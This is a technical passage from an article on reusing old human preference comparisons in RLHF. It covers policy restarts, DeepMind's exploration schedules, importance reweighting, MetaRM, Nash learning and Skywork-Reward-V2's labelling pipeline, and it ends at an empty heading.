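Wolf and colleagues also looked for a way to retain information from earlier rounds with less computation. They trained a separate reward model on each batch, kept all of them, and combined them. The policy could train on the average of their scores, on the lowest score, or on the score from a single reward model made by averaging the others' parameters. Using the lowest score protects against a mistake that only some of the reward models make. Suppose the first-round model gives a padded answer a score of 2.0, while the fourth-round model,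 trained on comparisons in which padded answers lost, gives it −0.5. Training on the average, 0.75, would still reward padding, but training on the lowest score would discourage it.

With the 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these combinations did clearly better than using the newest reward model alone. With 160 million parameters, using the average or the lowest score worked nearly as well by round four as keeping all the comparisons. A developer with larger reward models might therefore be able to keep the old models and discard the old comparisons, although running several models during policy training takes more memory and computing power.

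### Why restarting the policy worked best

In the experiments on old comparisons, every round started again from the original supervised policy and threw away the previous round's policy training. This seems wasteful. Wolf and colleagues compared it with two alternatives: continuing from the previous round's finished policy, and starting from a blend,

$$\theta^{\text{start}}_{k} = (1-\eta)\,\theta^{\text{start}}_{k-1} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1},$$

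where $\theta^{\text{start}}_{k-1}$ holds the parameters with which the previous round began, $\theta_{k-1}$ holds those with which it ended, and $\eta$ sets how much of the change to keep. With $\eta = 0.5$, the new round starts halfway between them.

Restarting gave the best results. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, with an average gold score no higher than zero in rounds three and four. Policies that restarted, with comparisons sampled in the same way, improved every round. The blend improved steadily but scored lower than restarting, and it couldn't fix the worst runs.

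One cause is that drift accumulates. The KL penalty keeps each policy near where its own round began, so a policy that continues from the last round can move further from the original every time. The other cause is that long optimization concentrates a policy on a few responses, which leaves few distinct responses for reinforcement learning to compare, even when the new reward model is better.

Less variety in a policy's answers probably also makes the new comparisons less informative. If a policy gives the same answer to a prompt 95% of the time, about 90% of the pairs it generates for that prompt will contain that answer twice, and labelling those pairs provides almost no information about people's preferences. Ibarz and colleagues encountered a similar problem in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

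A restarted policy doesn't carry over the previous policy's bad habits, and it trains against a reward model that has already been trained on outputs showing where those habits lead. But it also has to relearn anything useful in each round. Wolf and colleagues suspect that blending could catch up with restarting over more rounds, especially with larger reward models, which made blending noticeably more effective.

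### Google DeepMind's four schedules

Wolf and colleagues trained their policy for thousands of steps between batches of labels. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) nearly eliminated that gap. They trained Gemma, a language model with about 9 billion parameters, on up to 200,000 prompts with one comparison each. The labels came from a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and fitted to real human feedback. The same reward model scored the finished policies, so the caveats about gold models apply here too.

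The simulated labeller was realistic in one useful respect. When its scores implied a 73% preference, it chose the lower-scoring response 27% of the time, so the labels were noisy. The team compared four schedules:

| Schedule | Who writes the responses | What happens to earlier comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy, throughout | One reward model trains on the whole set |
| Periodic | A new policy after every 25,600 comparisons | Kept; the reward model and policy both start again and train on everything so far |
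| Online | The current policy, which changes after every 64 comparisons | The reward model moves on to the next batch and retains what it has learned |
| Uncertainty-guided | The current policy, as in online training, with an algorithm to choose which two responses to compare | As in online training |

Periodic training is close to Anthropic's method and to the combination that worked best for Wolf and colleagues, which was keeping all the data and restarting the policy. Online training has no rounds in the ordinary sense.

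The uncertainty-guided schedule starts with 16 responses to each prompt, which make 120 possible pairs. The reward model has 100 small networks attached to it, which start with different random parameters and learn from the same labels. Each network predicts which response the labeller will choose, and the algorithm sends the labeller the pair on which the predictions vary most. If half the networks give the first response a 90% chance of winning and the other half give it 10%, the label will be evidence against one half. A label would be less informative if every network gave the first response a 50% chance, because the networks would already agree that the pair was close.

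In one example, the prompt asks whether a remark about getting water from vegetables is positive or negative. The least useful pair of responses to label is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most useful is "positive" and "Neutral." Random selection would sometimes choose pairs like the first for labelling, and much of the retained preference data probably consists of such comparisons.

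The uncertainty-guided policy did as well against the starting model with fewer than 20,000 labels as the offline policy did with 200,000. This difference reflects both the use of fresh responses and the choice of which pairs to label, but only the effect of fresh responses bears directly on how preference data ages.

### Fresh responses or better-chosen pairs?

Asghari and colleagues plot the win rates of all four schedules against the number of labels. Periodic and online training both did much better than offline training, and the uncertainty-guided schedule did better still. *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter's review of the work, likewise concludes that fresh responses explain only part of the gain. The paper doesn't give win rates for the two middle schedules in its text, so we can't tell exactly how much each change in schedule contributed to the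 tenfold saving.

Periodic training is the best guide to the value of fresh responses because it is almost identical to the offline recipe, except that newer policies write most of the responses. Of 200,000 comparisons, only the first 25,600 would use responses from the starting policy. Those old comparisons stay in the training set, so the improvement also shows that a reward model trained on old and new responses together can guide a policy better than one trained on old responses alone.

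The difference between online and offline training is harder to interpret, because several other things changed. Online policies trained partly on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, while offline policies trained on two chosen at random. Online training also needed a correction to stop the policy from collapsing. The basic method makes the policy more or less likely to write a response in proportion to $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$, where $p$ is the predicted chance that the response wins. Each pair goes through training in both orders, so a response with $p = 0.8$ gets a push of $+0.3$ and its rival gets $-0.3$. For the correction, Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant to both pushes. A constant of 0.05, chosen here for illustration, would change them to $+0.35$ and $-0.25$.

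Without this "affirmative nudge", online policies improved for a while and then got much worse. A lower learning rate or an earlier checkpoint avoided the collapse, but with some loss of quality. The nudge may work by ensuring that training raises the probabilities of the responses it uses more than it lowers them, so that less probability moves to responses nobody has judged. Asghari and colleagues don't offer this explanation. DPO on stored pairs also risks moving probability to unjudged responses.

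The success of online training seems to contradict Wolf and colleagues' finding that continuing from the last policy was the worst option, but timing may explain the difference. Google DeepMind's policy received new labels after every small batch of updates, so the reward model could learn to penalise bad behaviour as it emerged. Wolf and colleagues' policy trained for 6,000 steps against a fixed reward model, and had already learned to exploit it by the time new labels arrived. Developers usually collect human labels on the slower schedule, so restarting is the safer choice for most of them.

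The online and uncertainty-guided schedules differ mainly in how they choose pairs, so comparing them isolates the effect of that choice fairly well. The guided version also used a larger scoring layer on its reward model, but the team found that this didn't help the other schedules. Earlier work also suggests that choosing pairs is valuable by itself. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) used uncertainty to select pairs and reached high performance with far fewer labels. They kept the language model fixed throughout, so newer responses from an updated model can't explain the reduction in labels.

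It is hard to estimate how fast preference data loses value, because an old comparison can be uninformative either because the model that wrote the responses is out of date or because the two responses were too alike to begin with. If a developer replaces 100,000 randomly chosen old pairs with 10,000 well-chosen new ones and sees no drop in performance, the result may be due to how the pairs were chosen as well as to their age.

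### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also say that a million labels in their scheme should match a billion offline labels. This is an extrapolation. They fitted each schedule's win rate $w$ to the formula

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

where $n$ is the number of labels and the constants $a$ and $b$ differ between schedules. The constant $a$ is the number of labels at which the fitted win rate is 50%, and $b$ determines how quickly losses shrink after that. If guided training with $n_g$ labels matches offline training with $n_o$, then

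$$n_o = a_o\left(\frac{n_g}{a_g}\right)^{b_g/b_o}.$$

The saving therefore depends on the ratio of the two exponents. In the measured result, 20,000 guided labels matched 200,000 offline ones, and in the projected one, a million would match a billion. Together these imply a ratio of about 2.2. If the true ratio were 1.8, a million guided labels would match about 230 million offline ones rather than a billion.

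The projection extends the offline curve from 200,000 labels to a billion, 5,000 times as many as in the data. It also assumes that both schedules would approach a win rate of 100% with enough labels. Offline training might instead level off, because even unlimited comparisons of one model's responses leave out what a much better policy would write, and then no number of offline labels would match the guided policy. The guided schedule might also level off first, which would shrink its advantage in labels. The thousandfold reduction in labels is therefore a guess about the shape of two curves, whereas the tenfold reduction was measured, at least for this simulated labeller.

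### More data, or the right data?

Keeping every comparison worked best in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, but it also gave the reward model four times as much data as the other rules did. The two rules that used 1,000 comparisons each provide the fairest test of age. One used only the newest batch, while the other took three-quarters of its comparisons from earlier rounds. The older set did slightly better, though it should have done worse if age made comparisons much less valuable.

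The advantage of keeping everything probably came mainly from quantity. Wolf and colleagues' models clearly learned something useful from 1,000 comparisons, but Gao and colleagues' reward models needed at least about 2,000, and extra data matters a great deal in this range. A laboratory with a million recent comparisons would gain less from keeping its old ones. If Aouad and colleagues' formula for best-of-$n$ sampling applied here, quadrupling the number of comparisons would raise the best achievable gold score by about 10% when starting from 1,000 and by about 5% when starting from 1 million.

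The equal-sized test has weaknesses. Wolf and colleagues ran the newest-only rule four times and the others eight times, and a slight difference between noisy averages doesn't establish that older comparisons are better. They also didn't train a reward model on 4,000 comparisons of the latest policy's responses, which would have shown how much three old batches are worth compared with three extra new ones. The new ones would probably be worth more, since a policy's newest responses reveal its newest mistakes.

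Restarting every policy from the supervised model that wrote the first batch of responses also kept the old comparisons relevant. The first-round comparisons covered what each later policy wrote at the start of its training, and the second- and third-round comparisons covered responses it might write as training continued. If a company moves to a new base model, its new policy may never write anything like the first batch, so the company can't assume that findings about old comparisons from policies that shared a starting model will apply.

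A more direct test of age comes from *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026), a study of language models that work together on a task. Training drew on comparisons from every round, with a decay factor $\lambda$ that gave older ones less weight. If each round of age multiplies the weight by $\lambda$, then after four equal rounds the training data divides up like this:

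| $\lambda$ | Newest round | One round older | Two rounds older | Three rounds older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 34% | 27% | 22% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 27% | 13% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 16% | 3% | 1% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The best setting depended on the training method. It was above 0.5 on all four tasks for the method with a reward model, and between 0 and 0.2 on most of them for the method based on DPO. The study suggests that a reward model needs varied data to learn the full range of the labeller's preferences, while DPO benefits more from a high proportion of good responses.

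That explanation fits how the two methods work. A reward model learns to rank, and a choice between two mediocre responses can still teach it that one fault is worse than another. DPO changes how likely the policy is to write the stored responses, so it gains less from pairs in which even the preferred response is worse than what the policy now writes. A developer might therefore keep a batch of comparisons for training reward models long after dropping it from DPO. The result comes from five runs of each setting on teams of cooperating models, and it needs to be repeated with a single assistant and human labels.

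The same study also tested training on one earlier batch at a time. Data from more recent policies generally gave better results with both methods, except on a task where the models learned so quickly that even early batches contained many good responses. This agrees with Anthropic's human test and Google DeepMind's offline schedule. Old comparisons do worst when they are the only training data. When combined with new ones, they can give a reward model more information about the labeller's preferences, while the new ones cover the responses it now has to score.

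Most developers face an easier choice than the one in these experiments. They have already paid for the old comparisons, so they don't have to choose between 4,000 mixed comparisons and 4,000 new ones at the same price. They only need to know whether adding the old ones does harm. At Meta, Nie and colleagues could fit old and new batches with one reward model, and Llama 2's chat model got worse at some things when the team dropped older responses.

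Keeping old comparisons is more likely to do harm when the labelling standard has changed. Old and new batches may then contradict each other, and a larger old batch can have more influence on training than the new one. Tests with a fixed simulated labeller can't reproduce this, because the labeller's standard never changes. The only human labels in the equal-sized tests came from Anthropic's workers, who were asked for helpful and honest answers throughout.

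Old comparisons can cause problems by outnumbering new ones, even when the standard stays the same. The simulated rounds were all the same size, but a company might have 500,000 old comparisons and only 10,000 new ones. If it trains on all of them equally, the new comparisons make up about 2% of the data, and the reward model will mostly learn to distinguish between responses that the policy no longer writes. The company can weight the new comparisons more heavily, or try to identify which old ones still resemble the new policy's writing.

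## Reweighting old comparisons to fit a new policy

A developer who can't pay for new labels can still change how much each old comparison counts. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama propose a formula for this in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The formula gives more weight to pairs of responses that the new policy is more likely to write. The developer then retrains the reward model on the same old labels, using these weights.

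The underlying technique, importance weighting, is common in statistics. If a survey of a town reaches too many retired people, a pollster can still estimate what the whole town thinks by counting each younger person's answers several times. But the estimate will be poor if only three younger people replied.

### The weight on each comparison

For a comparison to enter the dataset, a prompt $x$ has to come up, the policy has to write both responses, and a person has to prefer one of them. If the old policy wrote the responses, the probability of all this is

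$$p(x)\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y^{+}\mid x)\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y^{-}\mid x)\;P(y^{+}\succ y^{-}\mid x).$$

For the new policy, the expression is the same with $\pi_{\text{new}}$ in place of $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Dividing the new probability by the old one gives the weight:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y^{+}\mid x)\;\pi_{\text{new}}(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y^{+}\mid x)\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y^{-}\mid x)}.$$

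The terms for the prompt and the person's preference cancel out of the weight $w$ because the method assumes that neither has changed. Weighting can therefore correct for a change in responses, but not for new kinds of request or new guidelines. Training multiplies the usual loss on each comparison by $w$.

Suppose a policy gives short, medium or long answers. The old policy wrote them 45%, 45% and 10% of the time, and the new one writes them 10%, 45% and 45% of the time. Leaving out pairs of equal length, the weights change the old data like this:

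| Pair | Share of the old comparisons | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and medium | 69% | 0.22 | 15% |
| Medium and long | 15% | 4.5 | 69% |
| Short and long | 15% | 1 | 15% |

The right-hand column matches the mix of pairs that the new policy would produce.

To calculate the weights, a developer needs the old policy's probability for every stored response. Ackermann and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation, and it rules out using the method on much of the public data. Outsiders can't run the early assistant that wrote the replies in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and some of the summaries in OpenAI's data were written by Reddit users rather than by a model.

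An earlier method, Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), avoids the problem by weighting the DPO loss using only the new policy's probabilities. This is correct only if the old policy was equally likely to write any response. Otherwise, responses that were common under the old policy count too heavily, because the dataset already contains many of them. In the example, short–medium and medium–long pairs would each end up with a 45% share. Ackermann and colleagues still consider WPO reasonable when the old policy's probabilities are unknown.

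### Why more old labels may not help

Suppose people choose a medium answer over a short or long one nine times out of ten, and split evenly between short and long. Suppose also that the reward model is crude and can only add or subtract a fixed amount $k$ for each step up in length. On the old comparisons, the loss is lowest at $k = 0.63$, because most of the pairs show medium answers beating short ones. Most comparisons of the new policy's answers would show medium answers beating long ones, so the loss on them would be lowest at $k = -0.63$.

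A million more old comparisons would make the estimate of 0.63 more precise, but the reward model would still push the new policy towards longer answers. Applying the weights from the table to the old comparisons changes the estimate to $-0.63$.

A reward model that could give each length its own score wouldn't need the weights. It would score medium answers 2.2 points above answers of the other two lengths, which would fit people's choices exactly, whichever policy wrote the answers.

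The case for weighting therefore depends on reward models being unable to represent human preferences exactly, which statisticians call misspecification. Ackermann and colleagues assume this is generally true, and it probably is, since a model that gives each response a single score can't capture circular preferences. They conclude that ordinary RLHF is inconsistent, meaning that even unlimited labels on the old policy's responses would not lead to the best reward model for the new policy.

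The argument doesn't establish how large the error is. A reward model with billions of parameters can draw much finer distinctions than the crude one above. Its mistakes on new responses may come mostly from training on too few similar pairs, and weighting worsens that shortage by relying on fewer comparisons.

Ackermann and colleagues show that the correction can work in a toy problem where the policy picks points on a plane. The true reward has many peaks, and the reward model is a network too small to reproduce them all. Under ordinary training, the policy's true reward rose and then fell. With exact weights and a new reward model after every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to optimal in three rounds.

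They also prove a limit on the error that remains with a finite number of comparisons, $N$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the weighted reward model's loss on the new policy's comparisons exceeds the lowest loss that its design allows by at most

$$4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W\,C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

Here $W$ is the largest possible weight and $C$ the largest possible loss on one comparison. $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how easily this kind of reward model can fit random noise in $N$ comparisons. If the policy hasn't changed, the same bound holds with $W = 1$.

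The whole bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, while its second term shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{N}$. If the largest weight is 10, keeping that term as small as it would be without weights takes 100 times as many comparisons. The bound describes the worst case, and actual errors may be much smaller, but when the policies are language models the largest weight can be enormous.

### How few comparisons end up counting

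The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so small differences multiply. If the new policy makes each token 5% more likely, a 200-token response becomes $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000, times as likely. A pair of such responses gets a weight of about 300 million.

A handful of comparisons can then dominate training. Statisticians gauge this with the effective sample size, for which *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016) gives a widely used approximation:

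$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

According to *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018), people often interpret the effective sample size as the number of samples from the new distribution that would give an equally precise estimate. With equal weights, it equals the actual number of samples. Suppose a developer has 1,000 comparisons, of which ten have a weight of 100 and the rest 0.1. The weights add up to 1,099 and their squares to about 100,010, so the effective sample size is about 12. In the example with three lengths, where the weights vary less, 1,000 old comparisons have an effective sample size of about 300.

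Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, worked out how many samples the method needs. Under fairly general conditions, an accurate estimate takes about $e^{D}$ samples, where $D$ is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one. A comparison contains two responses, so its KL divergence is twice that of a single response:

| KL divergence of the new policy from the old | Old comparisons needed |
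|---|---|
| 2 nats | 55 |
| 5 nats | 22,000 |
| 10 nats | 490 million |
| 20 nats | 200 million billion |

Preference training often moves a policy further than this. In Song and colleagues' summarization experiments, DPO moved the policies 45 and 69 nats from their starting point. A reward model might need fewer comparisons than the theorem implies, because the theorem guarantees accuracy for a very wide range of quantities and a reward model can generalize from one pair to another. In that case, though, the accuracy would come mainly from generalization, and the weights would contribute little.

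The effective sample size can also be high when the old data is of little use. Suppose the new policy writes heavily padded answers 90% of the time, which the old policy almost never did, and otherwise writes the same mix of answers as before. Each response in an old pair is now a tenth as likely, so every pair gets a weight of 0.01. Because the weights are equal, 1,000 comparisons have an effective sample size of 1,000. But they represent only 1% of the pairs the new policy would produce, and none contains a padded answer.

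In this case the average weight shows the problem, because it should be close to 1 but is 0.01. Chatterjee and Diaconis use this average to prove that smaller samples fail. They also warn that the variance of the weighted sample is an unreliable guide to accuracy.

In theory, importance weighting requires only that the old policy could have written anything the new one writes. Language models meet this condition because they give every possible response at least a tiny probability. But weighting can only emphasize comparisons that someone collected. If two old pairs include a padded answer, weighting can make them count heavily, at the risk of training on two people's whims. If none do, weighting adds no information about padding.

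### Tests with nearly equal weights

Ackermann and colleagues tested their method on Reddit summaries and on a shortened version of AlpacaFarm. A supervised model wrote 278,496 pairs of responses, and a public reward model from the Skywork series acted as the gold reward model and labelled them. Each stage of their method has three steps:

1. Calculate the weights for the current policy and train a reward model on the weighted comparisons.
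2. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, so that the penalty now holds the policy near its latest version.
3. Continue training the policy on 100,000 samples with reinforcement learning.

In the first stage, the current policy is the supervised model itself, so all the weights are 1. The table shows how often each finished policy beat the dataset's reference responses, with the gold reward model as judge:

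| Task and model | Before preference training | DPO | WPO | Ordinary RLHF | Reweighted, two stages | Reweighted, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 47.0% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 64.5% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 71.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
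| AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 10.9% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 64.5% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The method beat ordinary RLHF in every row, by large margins on summaries and small ones on AlpacaFarm. The top row averages three runs, and the others come from one run each. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold reward model as both labeller and judge, three stages raised the win rate on summaries from 57.0% to 70.4%. The method needed no new labels and little extra compute, taking 653 minutes on eight graphics processors compared with 549 for ordinary RLHF.

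But the weights can hardly explain these gains, because they were almost equal. To keep a few comparisons from dominating, the researchers replaced each exact weight $w$ with

$$\left(\frac{w}{0.9 + 0.1\,w}\right)^{0.001}.$$

With an exponent of 0.001, this formula gives a pair a weight of 1.02 if its exact weight is 300 million, and 0.98 if its exact weight is one in 300 million. Flattening weights like this is a standard remedy. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) describes a similar one, tempering, which moves the two distributions closer together when there are too few samples. But the weighted data then no longer represents the new policy, and with an exponent this small, it still represents the old one almost exactly.

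An ablation with Pythia 1B on summaries points to a different cause:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 59.6% |
| With a reset of the optimizer and value network | 60.0% |
| With a new reference for the KL penalty, and the original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Changing the reference for the KL penalty accounts for 7.9 points of the total gain, which is 9.0 points with two stages and 12.1 with three. The rest could come from the weights, from retraining the reward model, or from chance. Each result comes from a single run, and in the main experiment the standard deviation of win rates between runs was about two or three points. The ablation has no run in which the team retrained the reward model with equal weights, which would have helped separate the effect of the weights from that of retraining.

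Stronger weights didn't clearly help either. In another set of single runs, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for ordinary RLHF. Raising the exponent thirtyfold produced no clear trend, though it probably should have if the weights were responsible for the improvement.

The benefit of a moving KL reference also seems to contradict Wolf and colleagues' finding that policies did badly when each round started from the previous round's policy. The amount of data may explain the difference, because their reward models were trained on only 1,000 to 4,000 comparisons and a policy could exploit them long before the round ended. With 278,496 comparisons, a reward model may stay accurate much further from the starting policy, and a penalty tied to that policy may stop training too early. Weakening the penalty improved ordinary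 RLHF in Ackermann and colleagues' tests, but not enough to match the full method.

These experiments support the view that a large set of old labels can guide a policy further than the usual penalty allows, but they are weak evidence for reweighting itself. The policies started from the model that wrote the labelled responses, so the experiments don't cover cases where a developer moves to a new base model.

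### New responses without new labels

Two other methods adjust the reward model using responses from the new policy. This avoids one limit of reweighting, because the reward model now trains on text like the new policy's. But nobody judges these responses, so the reward model's standard of quality still has to come from another source.

Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, tried two versions. In the unlabelled version, the reward model trains on the old comparisons and on unlabelled pairs of new responses to the same prompt. An extra loss trains it to represent the two responses similarly, so that it keeps what they share and ignores superficial differences. The risk is that it also ignores differences that matter, since two answers to the same question mostly share their subject, and which one is better depends on how they differ.

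The other version creates its own preference labels. The policy answers each instruction ten times, and a second model groups the answers that mean the same thing. If the largest group contains at least half of the answers, its highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred response, and a random answer from outside the group becomes the rejected one. The reward model then trains on these pairs together with the human-labeled ones.

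The made-up labels agreed with AlpacaFarm's simulated annotator only 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Having the old reward model choose between two new answers gave 56%. The method also depends on the policy's most common answer being right. If the policy makes the same factual error in eight answers out of ten, the error becomes the preferred response.

It also skips the prompts for which human taste matters most. It accepted a request for synonyms of "tenacious" because most of the answers agreed. It rejected "Compose a five word sentence describing your day" because no more than four of the ten answers agreed. The reward model would therefore still depend almost entirely on old labels for creative writing.

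Lang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on human comparisons and had people judge its answers against those of an older OpenAI model. Ordinary RLHF won 55.1% of the time, the unlabelled version 56.5% and the version with made-up labels 57.4%. With 805 test prompts, differences this small could be due to chance. When simulated annotators both supplied the comparisons and judged the answers, the figures were 46.8%, 49.1% and 50.2%. When Ackermann and colleagues implemented the made-up-label method themselves, it did worse than ordinary RLHF in three of the four settings they tried.

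Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, began with a different symptom. As they trained a policy, the reward model gave its responses increasingly similar scores, and so gave the policy less guidance. Their method, MetaRM, adjusts the reward model so that its scores spread out again. With $\theta$ for the reward model's parameters, each training step has two parts:

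$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\nabla J(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\nabla L(\theta').$$

$J$ measures how far apart the scores of several new responses to the same prompt are, $L$ is the ordinary loss on the old human comparisons, and $\eta$ and $\alpha$ are step sizes. The method first moves the parameters in the direction that spreads the new scores. It then calculates, from that point, a correction that better fits the old comparisons, and applies it to the original parameters. This roughly amounts to learning more from old comparisons that also help separate the new responses. MetaRM is therefore also a kind of reweighting, but it doesn't need the old policy's probabilities.

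Scores can spread out without ranking the responses correctly. If a good answer and a padded one both score zero, raising either by two points increases $J$ by the same amount. The only evidence of which deserves the higher score comes from the old comparisons, which may contain no padding. Dou and colleagues report that accuracy on held-out old pairs stayed about the same and that scores on new responses spread out, but they don't report how often people agreed with the new rankings.

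They did ask people to judge the finished policies. Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters trained on Anthropic's chats and OpenAI's summaries, both with real human labels, and the researchers repeated the process for several rounds. The table shows how often people preferred each round's responses to the supervised model's, with ties counted separately:

| Test set | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
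|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 48% | 63% | 72% | 68% | – |
| Helpfulness | 44% | 65% | 69% | 65% | – |
| Summaries | 54% | 57% | 63% | 77% | 69% |

People also preferred the best round's outputs to those of ordinary RLHF, by 67% to 5% on helpfulness, 58% to 18% on harmlessness and 54% to 27% on summaries. Old human labels can evidently support several rounds of improvement. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from MetaRM, because the comparison doesn't include ordinary reward models retrained over the same number of rounds.

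Each test used only 100 prompts, so a drop of four points means little on its own. But win rates fell in the last round on all three test sets, and they also fell when GPT-4 was the judge. Dou and colleagues conclude that the method has an upper limit that depends on the task. That is what one would expect if the old comparisons contain only limited information about the new responses.

### Comparing two responses instead of scoring one

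Another possible response to misspecification is to change the kind of model that learns from the comparisons. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads both responses together and predicts how likely a person is to prefer one to the other. They train a policy to write responses that this model predicts people will prefer to any other policy's. They claim that a preference model depends much less than a reward model on which policy wrote the training data.

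One of their examples involves three possible answers, here called A, B and C, and three equally large groups of people. One group always prefers A to B, another B to C, and the last C to A. Each group is indifferent between the answers in the other two pairs and picks at random. Overall, people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

No set of scores can fit this circle, so the best compromise depends on which pairs the data contains. If the old policy's data includes only A–B and B–C pairs, a reward model will score A above B and B above C, and will predict that 80% of people prefer A to C, when only a third do. A preference model can learn the three probabilities separately. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, each prediction is the share of people who prefer one response to the other, regardless of how often the old policy wrote them.

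Munos and colleagues qualify the claim by noting that, with limited data or an imperfect model, predictions for a given kind of response still depend on how many similar responses the data contains. In the example, a preference model's predictions for A–C pairs would also be guesses if it had never trained on such pairs. A pairwise model avoids the error caused by reducing preferences to single scores, but it still needs labelled responses similar to those it judges.

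They also argue that a developer could keep a preference model from round to round and add new data, while a reward model has to be relearned completely. The claim about reward models seems too strong. Google DeepMind kept one reward model from batch to batch in its online experiments, and Meta trained a single reward model on both old and new comparisons.

Munos and colleagues did not test either claim on old data. They compared finished policies on Reddit summaries, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, and they say the results aren't meant to show that one approach is better. A direct test would fit both kinds of model to the same old comparisons, then measure how well each predicts people's choices between a later policy's responses.

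## A small human set extended by model labels: Skywork-Reward-V2

Reweighting and similar repairs get more out of old human labels, but they don't cover responses that nobody has labelled. Language models can label those responses, and much of the public preference data already has labels from models instead of people. A model can label a new checkpoint's responses the same day, whereas human labels may arrive after the developer has moved on to another checkpoint.

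*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how slow careful human labelling is. At Skywork AI, a company that publishes open reward models, fewer than 20 trained annotators judged 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, spending between ten seconds and five minutes on each. At 2,500 a week, they would have needed 200 years to label the 26 million pairs that Skywork trained on. Only a specialist could judge some of the questions, and the team found models more reliable than its annotators on mathematics and code.

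Skywork therefore had people label a small set carefully, and used that set to guide models that labelled the rest.

### How the pipeline works

Skywork began with 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Models had written nearly all of the text. The team first tried generating new responses to the same prompts, but didn't have the resources to do so at that scale. The pipeline therefore corrects labels and discards pairs, but adds no new responses.

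The first stage starts from 80,000 pairs in Skywork's previous preference set. For each pair, a language model writes a short description covering the type of task, whether the question has an objective answer, how controversial it is, and what a good response should contain. It also writes a guideline for judging that pair. Annotators check the description and choose the better response. They may use search engines, run code and consult language models, but they must make the final decision themselves. Skywork calls human-verified pairs "gold" and model-labelled pairs "silver".

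The team then repeated this loop eight times:

1. Train a reward model on the silver pairs, and keep the checkpoint that agrees most often with the gold ones.
2. Find the gold pairs on which the reward model is wrong or unsure, and search the public pool for similar pairs.
3. For each pair found, look up similar gold pairs and show them, with the human choices, to several language models as examples.
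4. Have each language model judge the new pair more than once, combine its votes, then combine the results across models. The pair joins the silver set, while annotators add more pairs to the gold set.

The search in the second step concentrates on the reward model's weak spots. If $p$ is the probability that it gives to the human choice in a gold pair, the number of similar pairs to fetch is

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5,\\ \lceil 8(1-p)\rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5.\end{cases}$$

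A gold pair with $p = 0.4$ brings in eight new pairs, one with $p = 0.6$ brings in four, and one with $p = 0.95$ brings in one. The search compares prompts and descriptions, not responses, so if the reward model overrates padding, it will find similar questions whose answers may contain no padding.

The second stage covers the remaining tens of millions of pairs and involves no people. In one filter, the best reward model from the first stage checks each existing label. Pairs whose labels it agrees with stay unchanged, and the language models vote on the rest, again guided by gold examples. For another filter, Skywork trained a separate reward model on human-verified pairs alone. A pair passes if this gold reward model agrees with the existing label and either the language models or the best reward model agrees too. About 5 million pairs passed this filter without any new labelling.

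Skywork put every public pair with an original human label into the first stage's pool, where annotators or guided models could overrule that older label.

Liu and colleagues give no exact count of the human labels. They report fewer than 500,000 fully verified pairs, but nine months at their stated weekly pace would produce only about 80,000 to 120,000. At their estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 a pair, this smaller number would cost between $8,000 and $84,000. Even the upper figure is far below the $500,000 Lambert gives for a small vendor contract.

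### Scores on benchmarks and with people

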